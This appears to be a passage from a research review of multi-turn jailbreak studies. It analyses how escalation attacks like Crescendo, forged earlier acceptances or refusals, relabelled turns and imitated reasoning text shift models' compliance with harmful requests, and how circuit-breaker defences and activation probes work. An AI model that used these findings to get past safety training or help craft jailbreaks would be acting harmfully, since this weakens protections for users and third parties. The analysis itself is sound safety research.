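*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* studies the same issue by shortening the user's side of the conversation. It takes attacks that had already succeeded, removes the earliest user turns, and sends the rest, word for word, in a new conversation, where the target model writes new replies. It then finds the shortest run of final turns that reaches the original score again and expresses its length as a fraction of the whole attack.

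For two-turn attacks this fraction can only be 0.5 (one message is enough) or 1. It averaged 0.73 for one attack system against Llama-3.3-70B and 0.68 for another against Llama-3.1-8B, so about 54 and 64 per cent of those attacks, respectively, worked again from the last user message alone. In longer attacks the average was mostly between 0.5 and 0.6, and it was 0.51 across 111 successful five-turn attacks in a larger run. Both target models were released in 2024.

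When the last message succeeds without the conversation history, neither the model's earlier replies nor the user's earlier messages need to be in context, although the attacker may have needed those replies to write the last message.

The figures probably overstate how dispensable the early turns are. The researchers counted the shortest run that succeeded, so a five-turn attack had several replays in which a short run might succeed by chance. If no replay reached the original score, even with all the turns included, the attack had no measurable length. The main figures also cover only successful attacks, so they don't show how often the last message would fail on its own in general. The researchers acknowledge that repeating the replays would give more reliable estimates. Still, the result is consistent with GPT-5's figures in Kumarappan and Mujoo's table, and both suggest that a well-made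 last request can account for much of an escalation jailbreak's success.

### A large drop on the first turn

Li and colleagues also measured how far Llama-3-8B's final-layer activations pointed along the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations whose strength tracks whether it refuses. The value was 2.35 for the original harmful request sent plainly, 0.13 after STAR's first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.0081 after the third.

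Of the total fall of 2.36 points, 2.22 came with the first turn, when the model had granted at most one request. The main change at that stage was in the user's text, which now came with a role and softer wording. The researchers describe the fall as a steady decay driven by the model conditioning on its own earlier compliant replies, but those replies could explain little more than some of the remaining 0.14 points.

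Their map of the model's hidden states shows the same pattern, with one large jump at the start and small steps afterwards. They conclude that an attack can succeed without gradually eroding the safety boundary. That conclusion fits the numbers better than progressive self-conditioning does, and it implies that the user's opening message contributes more to this attack than the model's own replies do.

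This comparison is also flawed because the plain request and the first STAR turn use different words. A softer request might produce a low value in any conversation, and Li and colleagues note that harmless discussions of technical subjects or fiction also produce low values. A reading near zero therefore doesn't show that safety training has failed. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* offers a closer comparison for Crescendo. When the model receives only the final turn, its internal representations form a separate cluster. But the missing history again includes text from both the user and the model.

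### A hundred turns of persistence

All the conversations so far were short. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed much longer ones with three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful goals, one about specialised medical advice and the other about building weapons. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled each message safe or unsafe.

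Salmani and Lewis count the opening prompt as depth 0, so the assistant speaks at every odd depth. Up to depth 11, they explored every branch of a tree with two possible messages at each turn. To reach depth 101, which includes 51 assistant replies, they followed 2,500 unbranched conversations for each pairing of model and goal.

Between 85 and 100 per cent of first replies were safe. At depth 11, between 38 and 61 per cent were safe, and at depth 101, between 15 and 44 per cent. On medical advice, Gemma ended lowest, at 15 per cent, while Llama fell furthest, from 100 to 22 per cent. These are shares of replies at a given depth, so they can't be compared with success rates that count an attack as successful after one bad reply at any turn.

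The study never gives the model the late request without the history. Only the first reply lacks a history, and it answers a different message from the one at depth 101. Salmani and Lewis instead compare safety ratings for the user's messages and the assistant's replies. As the conversation went on, Llama Guard rated more of the user's messages safe and fewer of the assistant's replies safe. After depths 30 to 40, it rated about half or more of the user's messages safe. Salmani and Lewis reason that if the latest message alone determined the assistant's behaviour, gentler messages should have brought safer replies. They suggest that the assistant's earlier concessions remain in the context and make further ones more likely.

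That hypothesis is sensible and matches Crescendo's. But the separation only classifies the messages, without removing or changing either speaker's text. The whole context was therefore still growing, including the user's earlier harmful requests, which could have the same effect as the assistant's concessions. A message that Llama Guard rates safe can also be the most effective one. For example, "Whom does that leave?" would pass any classifier that read it alone. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this and state that their experiments don't isolate the mechanism.

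Self-reinforcement also does not easily explain how the decline begins. On the weapons goal, all three models gave safe first replies in effectively every conversation, so the first unsafe reply came after only safe ones. By depth 11, between 39 and 48 per cent of the replies were unsafe. Unless Llama Guard had rated early replies as safe when they already conceded something, the user's persistence or the length of the conversation must have started the decline, and the assistant's concessions could only have sped it up later. The judge may also have contributed, since Salmani and Lewis note that the adversarial context may influence a classifier that scores a reply with the full conversation in view.

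Apart from STAR's inserted refusals, no experiment in this group changes only the user's text or only the model's. Kumarappan and Mujoo could have done this with one more condition. Their user prompts never depended on the replies, so they could have sent GPT-4o Mini all five prompts without the four answers. A success rate near 33 per cent on illegal activities would have meant that the user's questions were enough, while a rate near 0.7 per cent would have meant that the model needed to see its own answers.

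## What happens when earlier replies are hidden, deleted or moved into the user's turn?

Kumarappan and Mujoo never sent their models all five user prompts without the answers in between, but other experiments come close. In July 2025 a Microsoft team took conversations that had ended in a successful jailbreak, hid the model's earlier replies in one test and moved them into the user's message in another. The team mainly measured the model's internal activations. In 2026 several groups removed the replies from ordinary conversations rather than jailbreaks, and measured whether the next answer got better or worse.

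### Five conversations and a defence called circuit breakers

The Microsoft study is *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, by Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues, including Russinovich and Salem, two of Crescendo's creators. The team used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model Meta released in 2024, and a version of it that other researchers had hardened with circuit breakers.

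Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, alter the model's activations on harmful text. Training needs a set of harmful prompts with harmful replies, a set of ordinary prompts with ordinary replies, and a frozen copy of the original model. Each harmful text goes through both the frozen copy and the copy in training, and the penalty is

loss = ReLU(cos(*h*_frozen, *h*_new)),

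where the two *h* terms are the copies' activations on the same reply. The cosine is 1 when the activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so the penalty vanishes at a right angle. A second penalty keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. When the hardened model starts on a harmful answer, its activations no longer lead on to the rest of it, and the text may collapse into repeated words and stray symbols.

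Zou and colleagues found that attacks in a single message succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time on average against the hardened model. Automated Crescendo did far better. Bullwinkel and colleagues report success in 54.2 per cent of attempts on the hardened model and 64.2 per cent on the original, across ten harmful goals. (They state that they made 20 attempts per goal, but one of the listed rates is 7.1 per cent, which 20 attempts cannot produce, so some attempts must have dropped out of the count.)

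The automated judges' verdicts did not always match what the team considered a successful jailbreak, so for the close analysis the researchers ran five Crescendo conversations by hand and checked the outcomes themselves. The conversations covered an incendiary weapon, self-harm, an illegal drug, phishing and a firearm, and all five succeeded against the hardened model.

### What the probe measures

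For each model, the team then trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations to predict whether a token came from the harmful training set or the ordinary one. They drew 2,400 prompt–reply pairs from each set and recorded 4,096 activation values for every token of every reply. On held-out tokens, the probes were right 99.7 per cent of the time for the original model and 99.9 per cent for the hardened one. These figures may be inflated, because the team seem to have split the data at random by token, so neighbouring tokens from one reply could have landed in both the training data and the test data.

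They next applied the probes to the last reply of each Crescendo conversation, the one that contained the harmful answer. That reply stayed the same, word for word, while the text before it changed. If *x* is the text before the reply, the measure is

*H*(*x*) = share of the reply's tokens that the probe classes as harmful, given *x*.

Because the words are fixed, any change in *H* must come from the context. But the model has no chance to refuse, because the researchers supply the finished answer, so *H*(*x*) does not measure P(comply | *u*, *a*, *q*). A low value means that the model's activations on a harmful text resemble its activations on ordinary text. This similarity may make the text easier to produce, but it doesn't establish that the model would produce it.

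The researchers compared four contexts. They plotted the results as bar charts and described them in words.

| Text before the fixed final reply | Share of the reply classed as harmful |
|---|---|
| The full Crescendo conversation | Low |
| The same conversation as one user message | Nearly identical |
| The full conversation with the earlier replies masked | Higher in some conversations, little changed in others |
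| The harmful goal as one direct request | Consistently higher |

In a related test, the team restored the conversation from its end, one exchange at a time. The harmful share usually fell sharply once they restored the second-to-last exchange, which makes sense because a Crescendo request relies on the reply immediately before it. The firearm conversation was the exception, and the team suspects that its subject fell outside the harmful examples used to train the probes. Each exchange contains text from both the user and the model, so we can't tell from this test which of them caused the fall.

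### Moving the replies into the user's message

When the team removed the assistant labels and sent the whole conversation as one user message, *H* barely changed. They conclude that the models "do not privilege assistant messages above user prompts containing the same context". This is hard to reconcile with the Crescendo paper's claim that a model pays particular attention to its own text.

The relabelling test also produced the study's only evidence of how the model responds when someone else writes its half of the conversation. When the researchers gave the hardened model the single-message version and let it write its own answer, it complied in four of the five cases and refused in the firearm case.

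Four successes out of five is weaker evidence than it looks, whether for or against an effect of the labels. The team picked these five conversations because they had succeeded, so the relabelled versions could only match that record or fall short of it. The one refusal might be due to the missing labels, or the original conversation might also sometimes end in refusal if it were run again. With one generation per conversation, we can't tell which. Still, if the model went further only when its replies were labelled as its own, we would expect more than one refusal.

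Merging the model's replies into the user's message removes the label that marks them as the model's, but other signs of who wrote them remain. The replies still alternate with short questions and sound like a chat assistant. If the model can recognize its own kind of text by its style, the test changed less than its designers intended.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much of a text's apparent role comes from its label and how much from its style. They took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in the labels for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool, and trained a linear probe to recover the label from the model's activations. Since the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only what the label itself does to the activations. For any token *t* it then gives, for example,

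assistantness(*t*) = P(assistant | *h*ₜ),

where *h*ₜ is the activation at that token.

The probes were tested on a harmless two-turn conversation between a user and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The test was run with the correct labels, with no labels, and with the whole conversation labelled as the user's. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that the probe assigned to each text's original role.

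| Text | Correct labels | No labels | All labelled as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | 74 | 75 | 82 |
| The model's reasoning | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| The model's replies | 96 | 92 | 92 |

The right-hand column is relevant to the Microsoft experiment. The model's replies sat inside a user message, yet the probe gave them a 92 per cent probability of being assistant text and a 1 per cent probability of being the user's. Ye and colleagues found a similar result in a larger test with 200 conversations and four open models, where each model had written its own replies. They put the whole conversation under the tool label, and the replies still scored between 85 and 98 per cent as assistant text.

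They also found that text imitating a model's private reasoning led several models to comply with requests they otherwise refused. The text lost most of this effect when the researchers reworded the same argument in plain prose. The more strongly the probe attributed the text to the model, the more likely the model was to comply. So, at least for reasoning text, a model can trust a passage as its own because it sounds like its own reasoning, regardless of how the passage is labelled.

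This makes the near-identical result in the relabelling test ambiguous. Llama-3 may give its own words no more weight than a user's, or it may give them more weight but have treated the relabelled replies as its own because they kept their style. *H* would hardly change in either case.

Ye and colleagues tested four larger, newer models rather than Llama-3-8B, so the second account is only a possible explanation of the Microsoft experiment. Their evidence that style overrides labels is also limited, because a linear probe picks up one direction in the activations, and a model could represent the label elsewhere and use it in determining whose instructions to follow. The label had some effect even on their probe, since user-written text in gpt-oss-20b scored 99.7 per cent as user text under its correct label and 87.6 per cent under the tool label.

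A better relabelling test would vary the style as well as the label. In the bookshop example, the assistant's reply might read, "The cook was at her sister's on the night in question, and the gardener was in hospital." The customer could give the same facts in her own style: "ok so cook's out, she was at her sister's. gardener was in hospital." An experimenter would put each wording under each label and compare compliance across the four versions. If neither the label nor the style makes a difference, the information alone accounts for the compliance. If the assistant's wording increases compliance whichever label it carries, the model is probably responding to what it takes to be its own text. Before scoring any answers, the experimenter could use the role probes to check that the reworded version no longer registers as the assistant's. The prompts would also have to avoid stating who is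 speaking, because Ye and colleagues found that such statements shift the probe's reading.

### Hiding the replies

Masking hides the text of the model's earlier replies without changing which turns are labeled as the user's or the model's. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' test, the conversation kept its length and user messages, but the earlier replies could no longer influence the final one.

When the earlier replies were masked, a larger share of the final reply registered as harmful in some of the conversations, including the one about an illegal drug. The earlier replies had made the harmful answer register as more ordinary. The researchers add that this may make a refusal, or the circuit breakers, less likely to trigger. In other conversations masking changed little, and the researchers suspect that the user's prompts were the main influence there.

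Their suspicion is reasonable, but a small effect could have other causes. The paper describes the mask as cutting the link between the earlier replies and the final reply, but doesn't mention the user's later messages, which could still carry content from the earlier replies into the final one. This would matter most when the user's messages refer closely to what the model has just written, as Crescendo's do.

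*H* could also hide an effect because it averages over the whole final reply. By the middle of a long answer, most of the relevant context is the answer's own earlier sentences, which the mask doesn't cover. Refusals usually come in the first few words, so context that strongly affects those words might barely change an average over several hundred tokens. The researchers could have reported *H* for the opening of the reply alone.

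When masking earlier replies does have an effect, the test can't show whether the cause is losing the information in them or losing the precedent they set. Crescendo's sentence test suggests that the information matters, but it covered only one older model and a single request.

The direct request consistently raised *H*. Bullwinkel and colleagues read this as support for their account of Crescendo, in which each prompt lacks explicit harmful content and so keeps the model's activations in a benign region. But the direct request differed from the Crescendo conversation in both wording and history. The study also includes the figures for a cleaner comparison, between the direct request and the last Crescendo request on its own. Neither has a history, so a gap between them would be due to the user's wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues discuss these two results separately.

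These results come from five conversations written by people trying to make the jailbreak work, tested on one small model and a hardened version of it. The team lists reasoning models and other multi-turn attacks as future work. A reasoning model puts more of its own text between the conversation and the reply, and masking only the visible replies would leave that reasoning in place.

### Deleting the replies from ordinary conversations

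Huang, Choshen and colleagues tested the user-turns-only condition on everyday chat in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026). They sampled 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds from two public collections, on subjects such as coding, mathematics, business and creative writing. At each round after the first, a model answered the user's latest message under each of several versions of the conversation history.

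The experiment gave Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 five versions of the conversation history. The first was the full history. The second kept the user's messages but replaced every assistant reply with a short placeholder stating that a response had been provided. The third replaced each reply with a one-sentence summary. The fourth kept only the most recent exchange, and the fifth removed the history entirely. GPT-5 compared each answer from a reduced history with the full-history answer and picked a winner on quality and on staying on topic. One author checked 80 of these verdicts by hand and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic.

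Deleting the model's earlier replies made its responses somewhat worse, though less than one might expect. By a criterion that ignores small gaps, the user-only history matched the full history on staying on topic for two of the four models and on quality for one. Keeping only the most recent exchange matched it on topic for all four models and on quality for three, as did the summaries. Removing the whole history never matched it. The user's earlier messages therefore help on their own, and the reply just before the latest request helps much more than the replies further back. The Microsoft team saw the same pattern when they restored one exchange at a time.

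The effect of removing earlier replies depended on the kind of request. In a second set of judgments, GPT-5 divided the users' later messages into new requests that need no history (36.4 per cent), follow-ups with concrete instructions (30.5 per cent) and follow-ups that only refer to something earlier (33.1 per cent). Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, the two models that lost quality overall without the replies, lost it mainly on the follow-ups. Nearly all the requests in a Crescendo conversation are follow-ups, so if these results carry over, deleting the replies should hurt an escalation jailbreak more than it hurts the average chat.

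In the main experiment, the replies in the history came from the original chat logs, so they were fabricated assistant turns for the four models under test. GPT-4 models had written the replies in the WildChat conversations. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with each model's own replies in the history. DeepSeek's 8B model and GPT-OSS-20B switched to doing better without their earlier replies, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better on quality with the full history. Plausibly, the logged replies were often better than anything an 8B model would write, and so were more useful as context. If so, the effect depended on the quality of the text rather than on who wrote it, though two models are limited evidence.

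Huang and colleagues also looked for harm caused by earlier replies. With these replies in its history, an earlier answer distorted a later one in 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 responses, for instance when the model repeated an invented fact or reused code the user had asked it to replace. In 96 of these cases, they replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length, from Wikipedia or a collection of Python code, and ran the model again. The judge found none of the distortions in the new responses, so length alone evidently wasn't the cause. But this result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't repeat an invented fact that is no longer in its history.

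In one of those runs, GPT-5.2 apologised to the user because its earlier replies had been "unrelated garbage text". An encyclopaedia article doesn't sound like a chat assistant, yet GPT-5.2 treated it as its own work, presumably because of the label. This is a single anecdote, and an apology is weak evidence about what drives a model's behaviour. It is relevant to the role probes because it suggests that the label still has some influence on a current model when the style points the other way.

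*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled experiment. It tested five models, including the 2026 models GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on tasks with checkable answers, such as code, database queries and arithmetic. A simulated user revealed each task in pieces over several turns. After each conversation, the researchers replayed the recorded user messages, replaced every earlier assistant reply with a neutral one-word acknowledgement, and had the same model write the final answer again. The user messages were the same in both versions, so the difference in score is due to the replies.

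Across 2,973 conversations, removing the replies raised the average score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, the average score rose by 0.069 when the researchers replaced each reply with one word, and by 0.068 when they repeated that word to match the original reply's length. These gains are nearly equal, which rules out a shorter context as the explanation.

The gain of 0.027 is small, but it is an average over conversations where the replies did no harm and conversations where one of them ruined the answer. Li and colleagues tested individual replies in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They neutralised one reply at a time and had the model regenerate everything after it. At least one change improved the result in 63.7 per cent of the conversations, while 57.6 per cent of all changes made no difference.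 The 63.7 per cent figure needs some discounting because each conversation got about six replays. On tasks scored simply as right or wrong, every selected conversation had failed, so a replay could raise the score but never lower it.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an effect in the same direction. Each model attempted 48 reasoning tasks. In 34 cases a model succeeded only without the dialogue history, and in 5 cases a model succeeded only with it.

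These studies show that a model's earlier replies can change its next answer even when the user's words stay the same, but they don't show whether those replies would make the model more or less likely to comply with a harmful request. In the tasks that Li and colleagues used, the user's messages contained everything needed for the right answer, and the model's replies were mostly premature guesses. In an escalation jailbreak, the useful material is often in the model's replies, and the user's short questions contain very little of it. None of the three studies measured whether a model became more willing to break a rule, which is different from writing bad code after a bad guess. Huang and colleagues also excluded conversations that an automatic filter scored as clearly toxic, so their sample probably contained few requests that a model would refuse.

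### The same deletion with harmful requests

A literature search found no study that has run the user-turns-only test on harmful requests. The closest is *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, which replays attacks with shortened histories, but these replays exclude earlier model text only when a single user message remains. The paper also found that extra history can hinder an attack, but it did not separate the effect of the user's text from that of the model's.

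The test would address this report's question more directly than anything in the Microsoft study. It keeps *u* and *q* fixed and removes only *a*, and it measures compliance by scoring the answer the model writes. It needs no access to activations, so it would work on current commercial models. Kumarappan and Mujoo's fixed scripts would suit it well.

Several details of the everyday-chat studies would cause problems in escalation experiments. For example, Huang and colleagues' placeholder states that a response was provided. This is harmless in ordinary conversation, but in an escalation it implies that the model has already answered several increasingly doubtful questions. The precedent would remain even though the content of the replies was gone. An experimenter could test the effect of this precedent by comparing a placeholder that implies an answer with one that records only that the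 text is missing. Any difference in compliance would be due to the apparent acceptance.

In the user-only condition, the same study added a system message with an instruction to focus only on the latest message. This is similar to pretext stripping, the defence that Kumarappan and Mujoo recommend. In a jailbreak experiment, the instruction could lower compliance by itself, so the user-only and full-history conditions should either both include it or both omit it.

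Hiding earlier replies can also make the last request unclear. If a placeholder replaces the replies that contain the alibis, the bookshop assistant may respond to "Whom does that leave?" by asking what the customer means, and a judge would score that as a failure to comply. The experiment therefore also needs a last request that makes sense on its own, such as "Who stole the spoon?", and should test both wordings with and without the earlier replies. If removing the replies lowers compliance only for "Whom does that leave?", they mainly served to make the question clear. If compliance falls for both, the replies also affected compliance in some other way.

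A request in standalone wording may also fail so often that removing the replies can't lower its success rate much further. With Crescendo's swearing requests, the explicit version failed almost every time even with the whole history in place. The researchers would have to choose requests that succeed perhaps half the time with the full history, so that compliance could rise or fall.

They would also have to rerun the unchanged conversations alongside the altered ones, several times each, and include conversations in which the jailbreak had failed. If the set contains only past successes, a few will fail on any rerun, even with nothing changed. Without that baseline, this ordinary variation would look like an effect of the missing replies.

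## Does an earlier yes or no change the answer to the same request?

In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) forged a model's earlier replies, making them acceptances in one version and refusals in the other. This comes closer to isolating the effect of precedent than deleting the replies does. They used questions about computer security, where the same answer may help one person test their own website and another break into someone else's.

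### 150 questions and two forged answers

The benchmark 3R-Bench consists of 150 questions posted on Security StackExchange, a public question-and-answer site. Three security experts reviewed 300 candidates and kept only questions that all three accepted. Fifty are benign, and fifty are ambiguous because the technique has both legitimate and harmful uses or the person asking doesn't make clear whether they have permission. The other fifty are high-risk, meaning that a full answer could directly help someone break into a system, steal passwords or spread malware.

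The team put the questions to eight models and sorted each result into one of four categories. A refusal gives no meaningful help. Bounded assistance is useful but leaves out the part that would let the user act, while compliance leaves out nothing material. A provider block means the company's service returned no answer from the model. In the compliance rates below, a block counts as noncompliance.

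Each forged history has five messages. The user asks the question, receives a forged reply, asks again, receives the same forged reply, and asks a third time. The reply either accepts or refuses the request, so the two versions differ only in the assistant turns. The baseline is the model's answer to the same question with no history.

The main comparison covers the 50 ambiguous questions on all eight models, for 400 matched pairs. The table gives compliance rates in per cent.

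| Model | Asked directly | After two refusals | After two acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 74 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94 | 78 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 48 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50 | 42 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66 | 40 | 72 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66 | 50 | 88 |
| GLM-5 | 76 | 38 | 94 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 96 | 92 | 100 |
| All models | 75.3 | 57.8 | 81.0 |

The model's compliance rate was 23 percentage points higher after the forged acceptances than after the forged refusals. It complied only after the acceptances in 106 pairs and only after the refusals in 13. The precedent made no difference to compliance in the other 281 pairs, with the model complying after both histories in 218 and after neither in 63.

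The forged refusals lowered compliance on every model, by 4 to 38 points, but the models seldom copied them. Of the 400 answers that followed two refusals, only 35 were refusals, compared with 9 when the researchers asked directly. Bounded answers rose more, from 76 to 128. Most of the lost compliance therefore became bounded answers, whereas a model that merely repeated its last reply would have refused.

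Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the exception in the acceptance results. It complied with 94 per cent of the questions when asked directly but only 70 per cent after two forged acceptances, a lower rate than after the refusals. The other seven models gained an average of 10 percentage points from an earlier yes, compared with 5.75 across all eight. MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 accounted for most of the seven models' gain. The 2-point gain for Opus comes from a single answer.

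GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the eight models tested, also scored the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored 64 of them and agreed on 60. Three experts then checked 200 answers from the direct and forged-history conditions and, after discussion, confirmed every label. These checks suggest there were few gross errors, but agreement reached through discussion is weaker evidence than independent scores would be.

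### Is a no stronger than a yes?

Compared with asking directly, two earlier refusals lowered compliance by 17.5 percentage points, and two earlier acceptances raised it by 5.75. Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal has the stronger effect, and in percentage points its effect is about three times as large.

However, compliance was already high, so an earlier acceptance had little room to raise it. When asked directly, the models complied 301 times and fell short 99 times. Acceptances produced a net gain of 23 and refusals a net loss of 70, each 23 per cent of the answers that could have changed in that direction. The odds of compliance were about 3 to 1 when the models were asked directly, 1.4 to 1 after refusals and 4.3 to 1 after acceptances, so refusals divided the odds by 2.2 and acceptances multiplied them by 1.4. Refusals therefore had the larger effect in percentage points and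 in odds, but not as a share of the answers that could have changed. Some of the difference in percentage points comes from the choice of questions that most models would answer anyway.

The forged answers also change what the repeated question suggests about the user. Suppose the bookshop's customer asks three times who stole the silver spoon. After two refusals, a cautious assistant might become more wary of her because she keeps asking. If the assistant has told her twice, her question is odd but not alarming, because she already has the answer. Some of the effect of an earlier no may therefore come from the user's apparent persistence.

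The direct question has no conversation history, so it is also not a neutral midpoint between an earlier yes and an earlier no. A third version with two non-committal replies, such as requests for more detail, would have shown how much of each change comes from having a prior conversation.

### Acceptances of something else

An earlier reply that accepts the same question may also answer it, so a model that then complies may only need to repeat that answer. To test this, Yang and colleagues ran a control on 20 of the ambiguous questions. They used forged replies of matched length that refused the question in one version, accepted it in another, and accepted an unrelated request about resetting a password in a third.

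The eight models gave 160 answers in each version. They complied 67 times after the refusals, 108 times after the unrelated acceptances and 123 times after the related ones. The unrelated acceptances account for 41 of the 56 extra compliant answers, or about three quarters. The other 15 occurred only when the earlier acceptance was of the same question, either because of its content or because the model had already said yes to that question.

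The control has no condition where the question is asked directly, so it shows only that an unrelated yes leads to more compliance than a related no, not that any earlier yes makes a model more willing. In the main comparison, the accepted history got 93 more answers than the refused one, and asking directly got 70 more, which is also three quarters of the gap. The control would have come out much as it did if an unrelated acceptance had no effect and the models behaved as though the conversation had just begun. The 20 questions were harder than the full set, so the match may be a coincidence, but the control doesn't rule out that an unrelated acceptance has no effect.

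There is also no version in which the model refuses an unrelated request, so the gap between 67 and 108 reflects both a change of subject and a change from no to yes.

### 400 pairs from 50 questions

The 400 pairs are not 400 independent pieces of evidence. The same 50 questions appear eight times each, once per model, and a question whose wording leaves its purpose especially unclear will probably be sensitive to precedent on several models at once. Statisticians express the cost as a design effect,

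1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of answers per question and ρ measures how alike those answers are. If ρ is 0, every pair counts in full. If it is 1, eight models add nothing to one.

Because the same eight models answered each question, the 400 pairs are not independent. Yang and colleagues therefore resampled whole questions, keeping all eight models' answers together, and recalculated the difference 10,000 times. Their 95 per cent interval for the gap between the two histories runs from 17.0 to 29.75 points, whereas treating the pairs as independent would give roughly 18.4 to 28.1. The wider interval implies a design effect of about 1.7, so the 400 pairs carry about as much information as 230 independent ones. Even so, the interval for the gap stays far from zero. The interval for the gain from acceptance is much closer to zero, at 1.5 to 10.25 points.

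Resampling questions also treats the eight models as fixed, so the interval describes only these models. It is weak evidence about other models, especially because five of the eight come from two companies.

Most answers were sampled only once, and a model may answer the same question differently on a second try, so the researchers repeated two smaller parts of the experiment. In one, five models answered 20 questions three times under each condition. In the other, all eight models answered 10 questions three times, counting the original answers as the first.

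| Comparison | Answers per condition | Direct (%) | After refusals (%) | After acceptances (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 400 | 75.3 | 57.8 | 81.0 |
| 20 questions, five models | 300 | 93.0 | 74.3 | 90.0 |
| 10 questions, eight models | 240 | 81.7 | 71.3 | 90.0 |

An earlier no lowered compliance in all three comparisons, by 10 to 19 points. An earlier yes raised it by about 6 and 8 points in two comparisons and lowered it by 3 in the other, where the direct rate of 93 per cent left little room for a gain. The third row shows hardly any asymmetry between the two effects. Answers after refusals also varied most between repeats, which suggests that a forged no more often makes a model's answers inconsistent than fixes them one way.

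### Benign and high-risk questions

After two forged refusals, the models still complied with benign questions 397 times out of 400. This fits the small number of copied refusals among the ambiguous questions. A model that followed its own apparent precedent regardless of subject would have refused the benign questions too. Precedent seems to matter mainly when the model might otherwise have either complied or refused.

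Escalation jailbreaks target requests like the high-risk ones, for which there is the least published evidence. The team ran the high-risk questions after forged acceptances, but the text gives no totals and only one example, in which MiniMax M2.5 refused a question when asked directly and complied after two acceptances. The team did not run the high-risk questions after refusals or the benign ones after acceptances. When asked directly, the models complied with about half of a sample of the high-risk questions (102 of 200 answers), so the compliance rate could have risen or fallen substantially.

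### Cooperative dialogues that lowered compliance

The last part of 3R-Bench gave a contrary result. The researchers wrote forged dialogues for 75 of the questions, 25 from each group. In each dialogue, the assistant explains the problem, judges whether the task is feasible and supplies a limited demonstration. The user then asks for another version. Every earlier reply is cooperative and on topic, so if the effect of precedent simply accumulated, compliance should have risen.

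Compliance fell from 74.2 per cent of answers when the researchers asked directly to 57.2 per cent after the dialogue. When the user added that the demonstration had failed, it was 60.3 per cent. Of the 600 pairs, 147 moved away from compliance and 45 towards it. In a repeat on 20 questions and five models, the drop was larger, from 78 to 39 per cent. Compliance fell most in Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5. Compliant answers to benign questions also fell, from 199 out of 200 to 180, so the drop was not only due to the models recognising harmful aims.

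This comparison changes the last request as well as the history. An explanation may satisfy the direct question, but the dialogue ends with a larger request, for another working demonstration. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions differ in presentation. The fall therefore doesn't show that cooperative replies make a model more cautious, since the same request might have succeeded no more often after refusals or with no history.

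GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra complied more often after the dialogues, possibly because OpenAI's service had blocked some of their answers to the direct requests. It blocked 19 of Sol's 75 direct answers and 10 of Terra's, but none after the dialogues. Sol gave 15 more compliant answers and Terra 7 more, which is fewer than the number of blocks that disappeared for each model. Across all eight models, compliance fell by 17 points after the dialogues, or by about 20 if every pair with a block is left out.

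The researchers also searched the answers for mentions of the earlier conversation and found them in 57 of the 105 answers that turned from compliance to refusal, but in only 14 of the 298 that stayed compliant. A model that writes about the direction of the conversation has clearly taken it into account, but the search only matched words, and the researchers chose the matching rule after seeing the data. A history of help on a doubtful task may lead some models to factor in how much they have already provided, which is the opposite of what Crescendo's creators suppose.

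### Refusals the models wrote themselves

Conversations in which the model really refused show a much larger difference, but a less trustworthy one. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) ran automated five-turn attacks on older models in several languages. Attacks succeeded in 54.7 per cent of all conversations, but in only 6.6 per cent of the 29 per cent where the model's first reply was a refusal, which implies a rate of about 74 per cent in the rest. Singhania and colleagues take this as evidence that a refusal left in the context makes a later success harder. But a model is more likely to refuse the worst requests at the outset, and it would be less likely to comply with those in any conversation. In 3R-Bench, where the request is the same either way, an earlier refusal lowers compliance by 17.5 points, which suggests that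 most of the larger gap reflects which requests the models refused. In the STAR experiments, Li and colleagues inserted refusals before a fixed final request, and these also lowered compliance.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, kept the last request fixed and had the models write the earlier refusals themselves. The study borrows a technique from social psychology in which someone makes a large request, is turned down, and then asks for something smaller. Each of the 60 test requests asks for one negative opinion, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Nine models answered each request ten times in each of four conditions: with no history, after answering a harmless factual question on the same subject, after refusing an exaggerated request on another subject, and after refusing an exaggerated version of the same request.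 An answer counted as compliance only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it complied.

The table gives the change in compliance, in percentage points, compared with asking directly.

| Model | After answering a harmless question | After refusing something unrelated | After refusing a larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −18.5 | +16.8 | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.7 | +0.3 | +13.7 |
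| Claude Opus 4.5 | −6.2 | +10.7 | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −15.6 | −6.5 | +16.7 |
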